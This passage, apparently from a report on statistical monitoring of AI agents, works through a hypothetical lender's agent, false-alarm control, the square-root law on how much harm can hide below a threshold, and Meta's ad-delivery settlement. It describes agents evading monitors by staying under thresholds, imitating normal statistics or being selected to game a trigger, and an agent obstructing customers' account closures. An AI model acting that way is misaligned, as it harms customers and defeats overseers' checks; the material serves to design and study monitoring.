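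CUSUM has no lifetime limit on false alarms, because even a fair agent will eventually set it off. The lender instead chooses the average time between false alarms, perhaps three years. Raising the alarm level lengthens that time but delays detection of real changes.

Betting methods can also watch for changes, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) mentions a family of them called e-detectors. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a test in which the operator registers a maximum acceptable rate of harmful events before deployment. Suppose the registered rate is 1% and the monitor bets that the true rate is 2%. Each harmful event doubles the monitor's wealth, and about 68 harmless cases cancel one doubling. The actual test spreads its bets over several possible rates. Ville's inequality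 limits false alarms here too, even if the events are not independent, as long as the chance of harm in each case stays at or below the registered rate.

### When the monitor sees only part of the system

An outside auditor might see each customer's group and the agent's decision, but not the income or credit score behind it. Consecutive decisions may then be linked in ways the auditor can't see. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) presents a monitor for this situation. The monitor requires an upper limit on the system's mixing time, which is roughly how many steps pass before the system's starting state stops affecting its behavior.

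In a test on a simulated bank with 171 states, most of them hidden, the conservative upper bound on the mixing time was about 170,590 steps. The monitor would need about a trillion observations to estimate the gap in approval rates between A and B to within 10 percentage points. It would need about 4 billion to estimate a simpler measure, the difference between the shares of all cases that are approved applications from A and from B. In practice, the estimate had nearly settled after 700 million steps, but the monitor still couldn't rule out any possible value.

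Most of these observations are needed because the limit is cautious, since the number needed is proportional to the limit. In a second, much smaller example, the cautious limit was 205 steps and the true limit was about 7.5, so knowing the true limit would cut the data needed by a factor of about 27.

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) shows that monitoring is much easier when the monitor sees the full state, and no longer requires knowing the mixing time. By the paper's formula, about 740 pairs of decisions are enough to estimate a gap to within 10 points with 95% confidence. This is a strong argument for giving auditors the agent's full records, although the paper assumes that the agent's behaviour stays the same over time, which may not be true of a real language-model agent.

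The 740 pairs are enough if the monitor checks once, at a time chosen in advance. The paper also covers monitors that have a 95% probability of all their estimates being correct. With a simple correction for repeated checks, the margin of error after 1,000 observations is about 2.2 times as wide as for a single check. Better methods reduce this widening but can't eliminate it.

Even with full records, a monitor can't be sure what an agent will do in the long run. Cano and colleagues give the example of a coin that always lands tails until some unknown toss and always lands heads after that.

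### Rare harm and false alarms

A company that monitors many agents also faces a difficulty because most campaigns are probably harmless. Suppose 100 of a million campaigns are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the alarms are real. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each would work for nearly a year to find 90 harmful campaigns. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

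The share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on how common the harm is:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of campaigns that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Researchers often test monitors on data in which harm is common, so their results look better than they would in use. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for AI agents. In test sets that mixed harmful and harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples.

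They then tested their own detectors at lower attack rates. With 2% of sessions under attack, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 gave 12.2 false alarms for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. Changing only how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. A lender whose honest customers often have complicated cases should expect precision near the bottom of that range.

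*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a detector with a precision of at least 97% on test data in which 87% of runs were failures. At a false positive rate of 10%, the same detector would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. The paper recommends choosing a threshold based on how many alerts the staff can handle.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, under which a useful monitor must miss no more than 25% of harmful cases and have a precision of at least 70%. It assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, based on the share of malicious requests from users. At that rate, a monitor that misses exactly 25% of harmful cases could flag at most about 2.8% of harmless ones and still meet the precision target. If 1 in 10,000 campaigns is harmful, as in the table, the limit falls to about 0.003%.

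A second check helps remove false alarms. If a reviewing model examined the 10,089 alarms, again catching 90% of the harmful campaigns and flagging 1% of the harmless ones, 81 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since the harmless campaigns that the first monitor flagged are likely to be harder to distinguish from harmful ones.

The base rate matters less for a lender watching its own agent. If the agent is rewarded for keeping accounts open, it may obstruct nearly everyone who tries to leave, which would make harm common among the cases the monitor checks. Rare harm is mainly a problem for companies searching millions of customers' campaigns for a few bad ones.

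### Twenty metrics at once

The lender will also want to track many metrics, such as reminders, plan offers and closure times, for several groups. If it tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The chance is lower if the metrics rise and fall together, but it is usually still well above 5%.

The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of metrics, so the threshold for each metric is 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the metrics are related. But finding the six-point gap then takes about 1,630 cases in each group instead of 855. In the betting test, the alarm level rises from 20 to 400, which roughly doubles the waiting time.

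Comparing several groups raises the same issue. Five groups form ten possible pairs, but Chugg and colleagues show that it is enough to compare each group with the next, which takes four comparisons. If all the neighbours have equal rates, all the groups do. This lowers the alarm level from 200 to 80. The shortcut works badly if the rates fall in small steps. With rates of 30%, 28.5%, 27%, 25.5% and 24%, neighbouring groups differ by only 1.5 percentage points, so the test would take at least 16 times as long as a direct comparison of the first group with the last.

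If the lender can tolerate a few false alarms, it can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method starts from each metric's p-value, the chance of seeing a result at least that extreme if nothing is wrong. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own threshold, which rises along the list. For 20 metrics and a false discovery rate of 5%, the first four thresholds are 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and 1%. If the smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 6%, the method flags three metrics, whereas Bonferroni flags only one.

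This method can fail when metrics depend on each other in certain ways. A version for betting tests, called eBH, avoids this problem. With 20 metrics, it raises an alarm if one gambler has wealth of at least 400, if two have at least 200 each, or if four have at least 100 each. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) draws on this method to search for unwanted behaviour in AI models, a task in which researchers may test many suspicions at once.

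A less demanding option is to treat the first alarm as a suspicion and test that metric again on next month's customers. A harmless metric has a 0.25% chance of failing two independent tests at the 5% level. The lender has to wait a month, but for a gap in hardship plans that may be better than investigating 20 metrics at once.

### What counts as normal

All these calculations compare the agent with a baseline, and a bad baseline can defeat a good test. The lender has four main options:

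| Baseline | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's past behaviour | This month's closures against last year's | Hides harm that was there from the start |
| Human staff | The agent's reminders against those that staff used to send | Staff may have been pushy or biased themselves |
| Other agents | The agent's closure times against those at other lenders | The others may have the same fault |
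| A stated norm | No more than four exchanges to close an account | Someone has to choose the number and defend it |

Past behaviour is the easiest baseline to collect and probably the most dangerous. An agent that has always asked departing customers around six questions looks normal against its own history, and it would look normal to Google's anomaly detector too. If the standard deviation is one question, a trigger set three standard deviations from the average would even flag an improvement to two questions.

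A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can also miss a slow change. If reminders rise by 5% a month, a trigger that compares each month with the last and fires at 10% will not fire, although the number of reminders more than triples in two years. Comparing each month with the original baseline as well would reveal the increase.

Ordinary cycles cause false alarms. Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon to examine how Google's app store moderated content in December 2025. Software alone made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often dropped below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. A monitor that learned what was normal from weekdays would raise an alarm every Saturday, so it should compare each Saturday with previous ones.

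Comparing an agent with the human staff it replaces can make it look better than it is. At the Chinese lender that Choi and colleagues studied, human callers phoned more often than the AI did, so even a rather persistent agent would look restrained. If staff used to discriminate, an agent that copied them exactly would also pass. The comparison also goes out of date once people no longer do the job.

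Other agents are a poor standard for judging an agent when they share a model, a supplier or an incentive with it. In the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, each agent's price would have looked normal compared with its rival's, because both were too high.

A stated norm doesn't depend on anyone's behaviour, so a monitor can use it to catch an agent that was harmful from the first day. Testing against a stated norm also takes less data. To show that an agent falls short of a promised offer rate of 30% when its true rate is 24%, the lender needs about 440 cases in total, whereas comparing two groups takes 855 cases in each. Equal treatment is also a stated norm, with a gap of zero as the baseline, so the betting test needs no history. For closure requests, the lender has to choose a limit, and a limit of four exchanges is easier to defend if the lender sets it before seeing how many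 its agent uses.

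## How much harm can stay below a threshold?

A trigger has to allow for chance variation, so an agent can do some harm without setting it off. Suppose 5% of customers' requests to the lender need a manual review, which delays them by a few days. The agent also sends some requests to review that don't need it, because delays keep accounts open. The number of necessary reviews varies by chance, so the agent can add some needless ones before the total looks unusual.

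### The square-root limit

If each of n requests independently has a probability p of needing a review, the number of reviews averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For p = 5%, the standard deviation is √(0.0475n). Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which a harmless agent exceeds about once in 740 tests. An agent can then cause up to 3 × √(0.0475n) more reviews than average without triggering the alarm.

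| Requests | Necessary reviews | Extra reviews below the alarm | Extra reviews as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 7 | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 65 | 0.65% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 654 | 0.065% |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 6,538 | 0.0065% |

When a company handles 100 times as many requests, ten times as many needless reviews can stay hidden, but the share of requests affected is a tenth as large. Each customer is therefore safer with a larger company, although more customers are harmed in total.

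The chance of an alarm rises gradually around the limit. An agent that adds 65 reviews to 10,000 requests sets off the alarm about half the time, since chance is as likely to push the total up as down. An agent that adds 22 sets it off about 2% of the time, and one that adds 109 does so about 98% of the time.

A monitor benefits from more data only if it adds the data up. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a month and adds 22 needless reviews every month. A monitor that judges each month separately would raise two or three alarms in 100 months, which staff could easily dismiss as chance. Over those 100 months, the agent would add 2,200 reviews to a million requests. That is about ten standard deviations above the expected total, so a check on the running total would easily detect the excess.

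### Hidden messages and radio noise

Researchers in steganography found the same limit. In steganography, a sender hides a message by slightly changing an innocent object, such as a photograph, and a detector tries to tell changed objects from untouched ones. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple version of the theorem. In its model, a picture has n independent pixels, each either 0 or 1, and the message uses about m of them. An untouched pixel is 1 with probability p, and a pixel that carries part of the message is 1 with a different probability q.

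If m grows faster than √n, a detector that simply counts the 1s eventually becomes as accurate as anyone could want. If m grows more slowly than √n, every possible detector eventually becomes useless. In the lender's case, each request is a pixel and each review is a 1. Any request that the agent decides to delay goes to review, so q = 1. (To add 65 reviews, the agent has to pick about 69 requests, because a few of them would have needed a review anyway.)

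The result about every possible detector means that the lender can't escape the limit by buying a cleverer monitor, at least while the monitor has only these data. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, trace the limit to relative entropy, a measure of how well data distinguish two hypotheses. For a small change, it grows with the square of the change. If x extra reviews are spread over n requests, the review rate rises by x/n, and the total evidence is about

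D = n × (x/n)² / (2p(1 − p)) = x² / (2p(1 − p)n).

D stays constant when x grows in proportion to √n. A standard inequality shows that, for every test, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss is at least 1 − √(D/2). With 4 extra reviews in 10,000 requests, or 43 in a million, D is just under 0.02 and the two probabilities add up to at least 0.9. They would add up to 1 for a monitor that ignored the data and guessed.

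Bash and colleagues studied a radio sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob at low power while a warden, Willie, listens for anything above the noise. In n uses of the channel, Alice can send on the order of √n bits while Willie can do little better than guess whether she is transmitting. If she sends more, either Willie detects her with a simple power meter or Bob can't read the message reliably. The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), that Willie knows its statistics, that Alice and Bob share a secret he lacks, and that Alice knows a minimum level for his noise. If she doesn't know that minimum, she has to send somewhat less.

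The comparison with the lender is imperfect. Bob has to read the message, but a needless delay harms a customer whether or not anyone decodes it, so an extra review corresponds to a changed pixel rather than to a bit of the message.

Experiments also give the law some support. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested it on three real steganography methods, and Ker reports that it showed up in the performance of the detectors then in use. The law holds for some pictures in which neighbouring pixels depend on each other, as well as for independent pixels, which Ker calls unrealistic. A lender's requests also depend on each other. If a computer fault sends 200 of them to review at once, the review count varies by more than the formula allows, and more harm can go undetected.

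### When more data do not help

*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the square-root law with "a pinch of salt", because under other assumptions the amount that can be hidden grows in direct proportion to n. A monitor can face the same proportional growth in two ways.

The first is perfect imitation. Ker notes that a sender who can exactly match the statistics of untouched pictures is undetectable, however much data the detector has. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, therefore prove their square-root limit for channels on which no mixture of other signals looks the same as silence. If the lender's agent sends exactly 5% of requests to review but picks the customers for bad reasons, the number of reviews is the same as if it had picked them for good ones. All 500 reviews in 10,000 requests could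 be unjustified, or all 50,000 in a million. A trigger on the review rate limits only the excess reviews, so the lender also has to look at who gets reviewed and why.

The second is uncertainty about the baseline. Suppose the lender's best estimate is that 5% of requests need a review, but the true figure could be half a percentage point higher or lower. To avoid accusing a harmless agent, the monitor has to tolerate 5.5%. If the true figure is 5%, this is how many extra reviews stay below the alarm:

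| Requests | Baseline known to be 5% | Baseline could be as high as 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65 | 118 |
| 1,000,000 | 654 | 5,684 |
| 100,000,000 | 6,538 | about 507,000 |

Of the 5,684 hidden reviews in a million requests, the uncertainty accounts for 5,000 and chance for only 684. Beyond about 19,000 requests, the uncertainty accounts for more hidden reviews than chance does, and extra data barely reduce the hidden share.

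The same thing happens in radio when Willie isn't sure how loud his own noise is. But *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) argues that earlier work exaggerated how safe this makes Alice, because it assumed the noise level that was worst for Willie. The same objection applies to the lender. Suppose the true baseline is equally likely to be anywhere from 4.5% to 5.5%, and a monitor with unlimited data raises an alarm above 5.5%. An agent that adds half a percentage point then has a 50% chance of being caught, and one that adds a tenth of a point has a 10% chance. So 5,000 extra reviews in a million can stay hidden, but an agent could not count on it.

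Some uncertainty shrinks with more data. If the lender estimates the baseline from a harmless sample as large as the log it is checking, the number that can stay hidden rises only from 65 to 92 in 10,000 requests, and from 654 to 925 in a million, so it still grows with the square root of the number of requests. Ker's *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) reports a parallel to the square root law for detectors with imperfect knowledge. Uncertainty is more damaging when no record can resolve it, such as when the lender's staff disagree about which requests need a review.

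A changing business can keep the baseline uncertain indefinitely. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists several ways to beat the square-root law, including a "friendly jammer" that adds randomness so the warden can't tell what is normal. New products and software updates could unintentionally have the same effect at the lender. More monitors wouldn't necessarily help. *SNR Wall for Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Using Generalized Energy Detector* (2017) considers a group of radio detectors that pool their results and derives a "wall", a signal strength below which detection fails however long they listen.

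### What happened with the $10,000 threshold

Some bank customers have long stayed below a reporting threshold on purpose. US banks must report cash transactions by or for one person that total more than $10,000 in a business day. Someone who wants to avoid the report can make several smaller deposits, which would each be lawful without that aim. In 1986 Congress made this a separate crime, called structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans structuring a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

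Under the regulations, structuring can involve any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), guidance that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, issued with four other agencies. The total doesn't have to exceed $10,000 at any single bank on any single day.

The law covers the pattern, but a bank still has to recognise it. A restaurant that takes in $9,500 in cash every day has an innocent reason to deposit just under $10,000. FinCEN says deposits near the threshold are not enough by themselves to require a report of suspicious activity. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that someone designed them to avoid the $10,000 report.

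Officials believe banks have spent too much effort on harmless cases. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a law firm's summary, reports that Treasury Under Secretary Hurley called the time and expense of reporting structuring data on legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary. In a press release from FinCEN (2025), he promised to "de-prioritize low-value activity". But the guidance gives no figure for how many alerts or reports prove useful, so it is hard to tell how much work is wasted. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds and might take account of how long a bank has known a customer. Higher thresholds would spare more restaurants from being reported, but would also let larger sums pass unreported.

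The lender's limit of seven messages a week has the same weakness. The agent could send seven to each of 10,000 customers, or 70,000 a week, without triggering an alarm. The square-root limit doesn't apply here because each customer has a separate allowance. The monitor could also count how many customers receive exactly seven messages, since a cluster there suggests that the limit is affecting how many are sent. But a per-action check that blocks the eighth message would also produce that cluster, so the lender would have to find out why those customers were getting so many messages.

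Financial markets have a similar offence called spoofing. US law on futures trading bans placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can accept it, because such orders give a false impression of demand. Traders often cancel orders for good reasons, so a single cancelled order looks lawful. Investigators therefore look for a pattern, such as a trader cancelling nearly all their large orders on one side of the market while completing small ones on the other.

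Structuring and spoofing both depend on a person's purpose, so they are poor models for an agent that has no purpose a court would recognise. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is a better model because it also covers orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and a regulator doesn't always have to prove intent. Under a similar rule for the lender, the test would be whether its reviews were likely to stop customers from leaving.

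### Secret and random thresholds

Keeping the threshold secret within the monitoring team prevents anyone else from deliberately aiming just below it, but doesn't give the monitor any more evidence. Random variation hides the 65 extra reviews, and an agent that adds them by accident benefits as much as one that knows the threshold. Each alarm also reveals a little about the threshold, because it shows that some level of activity was too high.

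The monitor could also change the threshold at random, for example by drawing a new one each month between one and five standard deviations above the average. The table compares this with two fixed thresholds for 10,000 requests.

| Extra reviews | Fixed at 3 | Random from 1 to 5 | Fixed at 2.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 22 | 2% | 10% | 15% |
| 44 | 16% | 27% | 49% |
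| 109 | 98% | 90% | 99.9% |

The random threshold catches small excesses more often than a fixed one at three standard deviations, but it also causes about 15 times as many false alarms. A fixed threshold with the same false alarm rate detects more in every row. Random thresholds therefore weaken the test, and they are worthwhile only if they deter someone who would otherwise adapt to a known threshold. They make more sense for exact counts, such as seven messages a week, because anyone who knows a fixed limit can stay just below it with no risk of exceeding it by chance.

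Random choice may be more useful for deciding how to combine evidence. Ker describes a contest in which one side spreads a hidden message over many pictures and the other pools the evidence from all of them. He says this game has no "pure" solution, meaning that neither side can safely stick to one fixed strategy. In 2010, researchers had solved only a few special cases and knew of no good general way to pool the evidence.

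If the limit is secret, a lender can't test whether its agent complies before releasing it. The lender may send fewer useful reminders to be safe, or hire a former regulator who can guess the limit, which small lenders can rarely afford. Customers and courts also can't judge whether the limit is reasonable.

It would be better to publish the standard and keep secret only which cases the auditors will examine. A lender would know that closing an account should take no more than four exchanges, but not which conversations the auditors will read. Bash and colleagues follow the same principle in their radio system, where Willie may know everything except one shared secret. A monitor that fails once people know how it works is fragile, since staff change jobs and documents leak.

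### Reducing what can hide

The lender can also reduce the amount that can be hidden by explaining more of the normal variation. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) let Willie subtract what he can predict before he tests for a signal, so what Alice can hide depends on the noise that remains. Suppose 5% of the lender's requests have a missing document or a suspicious login, and 81% of those need a review, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall review rate is still 5%, but a monitor that accounts for the type of request can lower the hidden number from 65 to 39 in 10,000 requests.

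Combining several measures can also reduce the amount of harm that stays hidden. If needless reviews shift four independent measures by the same number of standard deviations, combining the measures halves that amount. In practice, longer waits, repeated requests and abandoned closures rise and fall together, so the gain would be smaller. An extra measure is most useful when it captures something the first one can't, such as whether the agent reviews one group of customers more than another.

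Neither approach determines what the baseline should be. To estimate it, the lender could send a random sample of requests to reviewers who gain nothing from delays. This works even if the business keeps changing, because the sample comes from the same period. If the reviewers handle 100,000 of a million requests, the agent can hide about 2,000 extra reviews among the other 900,000, compared with at least 4,500 when the baseline is uncertain by half a percentage point. Sampling also restores the square-root limit, provided the sample grows with the number of requests. But it takes a lot of human work, and the lender still has to trust the reviewers' judgement.

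As with the trial of a shorter closure process, the lender can use this random split to measure effects on people, such as how many eventually close their accounts or pay an avoidable fee. This could reveal an agent that reviews the right number of customers but picks those most likely to give up, though chance still affects the results.

### Staying under the threshold without a plan

An agent can end up just below a threshold even if nobody intends it to. Suppose the lender tests many versions of its agent, discards any that set off the trigger on closure requests, and keeps the one that retains the most accounts. If every extra question makes a few more customers give up, the lender will keep a version that uses all four permitted exchanges, whether or not the customer's request needs them. Training can produce the same result gradually if the agent loses points for setting off the trigger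 and gains points for accounts that stay open.

The agent's reasoning might not mention the trigger, because the selection happened outside that reasoning. A search for deception would then find nothing, although closures in the log would cluster at four exchanges.

To guard against this, the lender could keep some measures out of training and version testing and use them only for audits. But then it couldn't use those measures to train the agent to avoid the harm they reveal. The audits would also become less independent over time, because each time the lender rejects a version based on an audit, that audit becomes part of the selection process. After enough rounds, the surviving agent may do well on the audit's measures but still harm customers in ways they don't capture.

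## What happened when Meta had to meet a distributional limit?

From 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, had to meet a numerical limit on how much the audiences of its housing advertisements could differ from the people eligible to see them. The limit applied to whole audiences, since showing an advertisement to one person breaks no rule. Meta met its targets in every period with a published review, but outside researchers found that its method also reduced the number of people who saw each advertisement.

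### The 2022 settlement

The US Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department objected to targeting options based on traits such as race, to a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's chosen audience, and to the software that determined which members of an audience saw an advertisement. Earlier audits had found that delivery of job advertisements was skewed even when the targeting was neutral.

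The two sides announced a settlement the same day, and the court approved it on 27 June. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed, gave up the look-alike tool for housing advertisements, and agreed to build a new delivery system. The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, and the pressure came instead from the department's right to resume the lawsuit if it found the new system inadequate. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had sued the company several times, told ProPublica that the settlement showed that removing algorithmic bias had always been a matter of will, not feasibility.

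### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the limit works. An advertisement's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one advertisement of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Each showing is called an impression. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the impressions that this audience received in those 30 days, and its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of the housing advertisement itself. The variance (which has nothing to do with the usual statistical term) is half the sum of the gaps:

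variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratio is 50% each for men and women, but men get 40% of the advertisement's impressions and women get 60%. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the baseline. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates their race with BISG. For race, the sum covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other.

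A 10% limit on this measure still allows large differences between groups. The advertisement in the example just meets the limit, but men saw it at only two-thirds of the rate for women, which would fail the four-fifths rule. An advertisement can even meet the limit when a small group sees none of its impressions. If that group has an eligible ratio of 8%, the variance can be as low as 8%.

The baseline depends partly on Meta's own past behaviour. If an audience contains equal numbers of men and women, but the women saw twice as many advertisements last month, the eligible ratio is one-third men to two-thirds women. A housing advertisement shown to women twice as often as to men then has a variance of zero. That is reasonable if the women spend more time on Facebook, but less so if Meta's software was already directing more advertisements to them.

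Meta didn't have to meet the limit for every advertisement. The two sides agreed on the share of housing advertisements that had to meet it in each four-month period, and these were the final targets:

| Limit on variance | Advertisements with at least 300 impressions | Advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
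| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Chance explains only some of this slack. If software picked viewers at random from a half-male audience, about 8% of advertisements with 300 impressions would exceed the 5% limit for sex. With 1,000 impressions, only about 0.2% would, yet the target allows 15.5%. The rates expected from chance would be somewhat higher in practice because one person can see an advertisement several times, but most of the slack for advertisements with more impressions seems to allow for imperfect control and noisy data.

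### Changing the bids

Meta called its new software the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) describes the system's purpose as helping to "advance the equitable distribution of ads".

Whenever a user could see an advertisement, Meta runs an auction among the advertisements that target that user. The one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

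The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each user.

VRS multiplies the bid by a number that raises or lowers the chance of winning. For example, a housing advertisement with a bid of $2, an estimated action rate of 3% and a quality score worth 2 cents has a total value of 8 cents, so it loses to a rival worth 9 cents. If its audience has too few men and the user seems likely to be a man, VRS might multiply the bid by 1.5, which would raise the total value to 11 cents and win the auction. For a user from a group that has already seen too much of it, a multiplier of 0.5 would cut the total value to 5 cents.

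A machine-learning model determines whether the bid goes up or down. Its inputs are the latest measurement of the advertisement's variance, which includes random noise to protect privacy, and an embedding that summarises the user. The model doesn't receive the user's race or sex, but the embedding presumably reflects them to some extent, since the adjustments wouldn't work otherwise.

VRS changes the odds in many auctions, measures the variance again and adjusts. Unlike a per-action check, it blocks nothing. In the tests by Imana and colleagues, VRS began to take effect within a few hours.

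### What the reviewer could check

The settlement required an independent reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department consented. Guidehouse's reports give these results for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions and a variance of at most 10%:

| Period | Target for sex | Result for sex | Target for race | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
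| First period, reported June 2023 | 82.6% | 89.7% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| September–December 2023 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| January–April 2024 | 91.7% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| May–August 2024 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

Guidehouse also verified that Meta complied from May to August 2023. The targets were lower in the first period because the agreement phased them in.

At first, the results for race were only one or two points above the full target. A company that tuned its system to pass would get results like these, but so would one that tried hard and found race difficult to estimate. Even in the best period, 14.5% of these advertisements exceeded the 10% limit for race.

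Guidehouse recalculated every figure for its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), as it did for its other reports, and got exactly the same results as Meta. This shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but both calculations started from totals that Meta supplied. The Justice Department had announced that Meta must provide any information needed to verify compliance, with the court settling disputes. Yet Guidehouse had no data on individual users from the reporting periods, so it tested Meta's methods on an invented dataset representing ten days of delivery. Imana and colleagues add that Guidehouse ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs.

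The invented data still proved useful, because while investigating the results Meta found a fault in the software that sampled users to estimate the eligible ratio. The software was supposed to draw 6,000 users per sample, but in late 2023 only about 73% of samples were complete, according to Guidehouse. Over 99.7% of samples contained at least 385 users, which Guidehouse considered enough because it gives a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin seems generous, since it is as wide as the stricter limit on variance. For the smaller samples, Guidehouse estimated how far the fault could have inflated the results and found that Meta would still have passed. Meta replaced the software in January 2024.

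Guidehouse also found that Meta had left some housing advertisements out of the calculation for early 2024 because advertisers had labelled them with a second category, such as credit. Meta still passed when Guidehouse included them. The results changed with the probability cutoff used to assign people to racial groups with BISG. Guidehouse accepted Meta's cutoff of 50% as standard practice.

### Testing VRS from the outside

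Imana and colleagues ran each of their test advertisements with and without VRS. Meta's rules require real housing advertisements to be labelled, so they used other advertisements and labelled one copy of each as housing, which they inferred would switch VRS on.

They used six advertisements: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial services. Each ran on three audiences for the test of race and three for the test of sex, which made 36 pairs. Every audience list contained 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The two copies in a pair went to different but similar audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other.

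VRS reduced the variance for race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance for sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS, so there was less to correct.

These figures depend on an estimate of the eligible ratio, which outsiders can't see. The researchers estimated it as the average delivery ratio of all their VRS advertisements, 42% Black and 58% white. This is partly circular, since advertisements tend to be close to their own average. But advertisements with very different content all ended up near the same ratio, which would be hard to explain if VRS had no effect.

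Along with this improvement, VRS on average reduced the number of people each advertisement reached for the same money by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement under VRS, including the group that had been missing out.

The experiment was limited to small campaigns in one state, none of which advertised housing. If the housing label changes anything else about how Meta delivers an advertisement, that change would also be counted as an effect of VRS. The researchers corrected an error in their figures for men after publication and say the correction doesn't affect their conclusions.

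Perhaps their most useful result concerns advertisements for jobs and credit. Meta had chosen to extend VRS to both, but no agreed target applied to them. The researchers labelled copies of the hair-product advertisement in different ways and measured the Black share of impressions:

| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None, so no VRS | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

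With the employment and credit labels, the variance stayed above 10%. This result comes from one advertisement shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta made VRS reduce variance much more where a court could enforce a numerical limit.

### Three ways to pass without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues identify three gaps in the settlement's terms. They don't show that Meta exploited the first two on purpose.

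**The limit is measured in impressions, so it can miss differences in how many people see an ad.** If a housing ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women each get half of the impressions. If the eligible audience is also half men and half women, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men saw the ad. Counting the people reached in each group would fix this.

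**Every advertisement counts equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million.** Meta could therefore apply VRS to the small ones and leave the largest in the share allowed to exceed the limit. To see how much this could matter, the researchers took nearly 33,000 political advertisements on Meta, with 1.3 billion impressions in total, and assumed that housing advertisements vary similarly in size.

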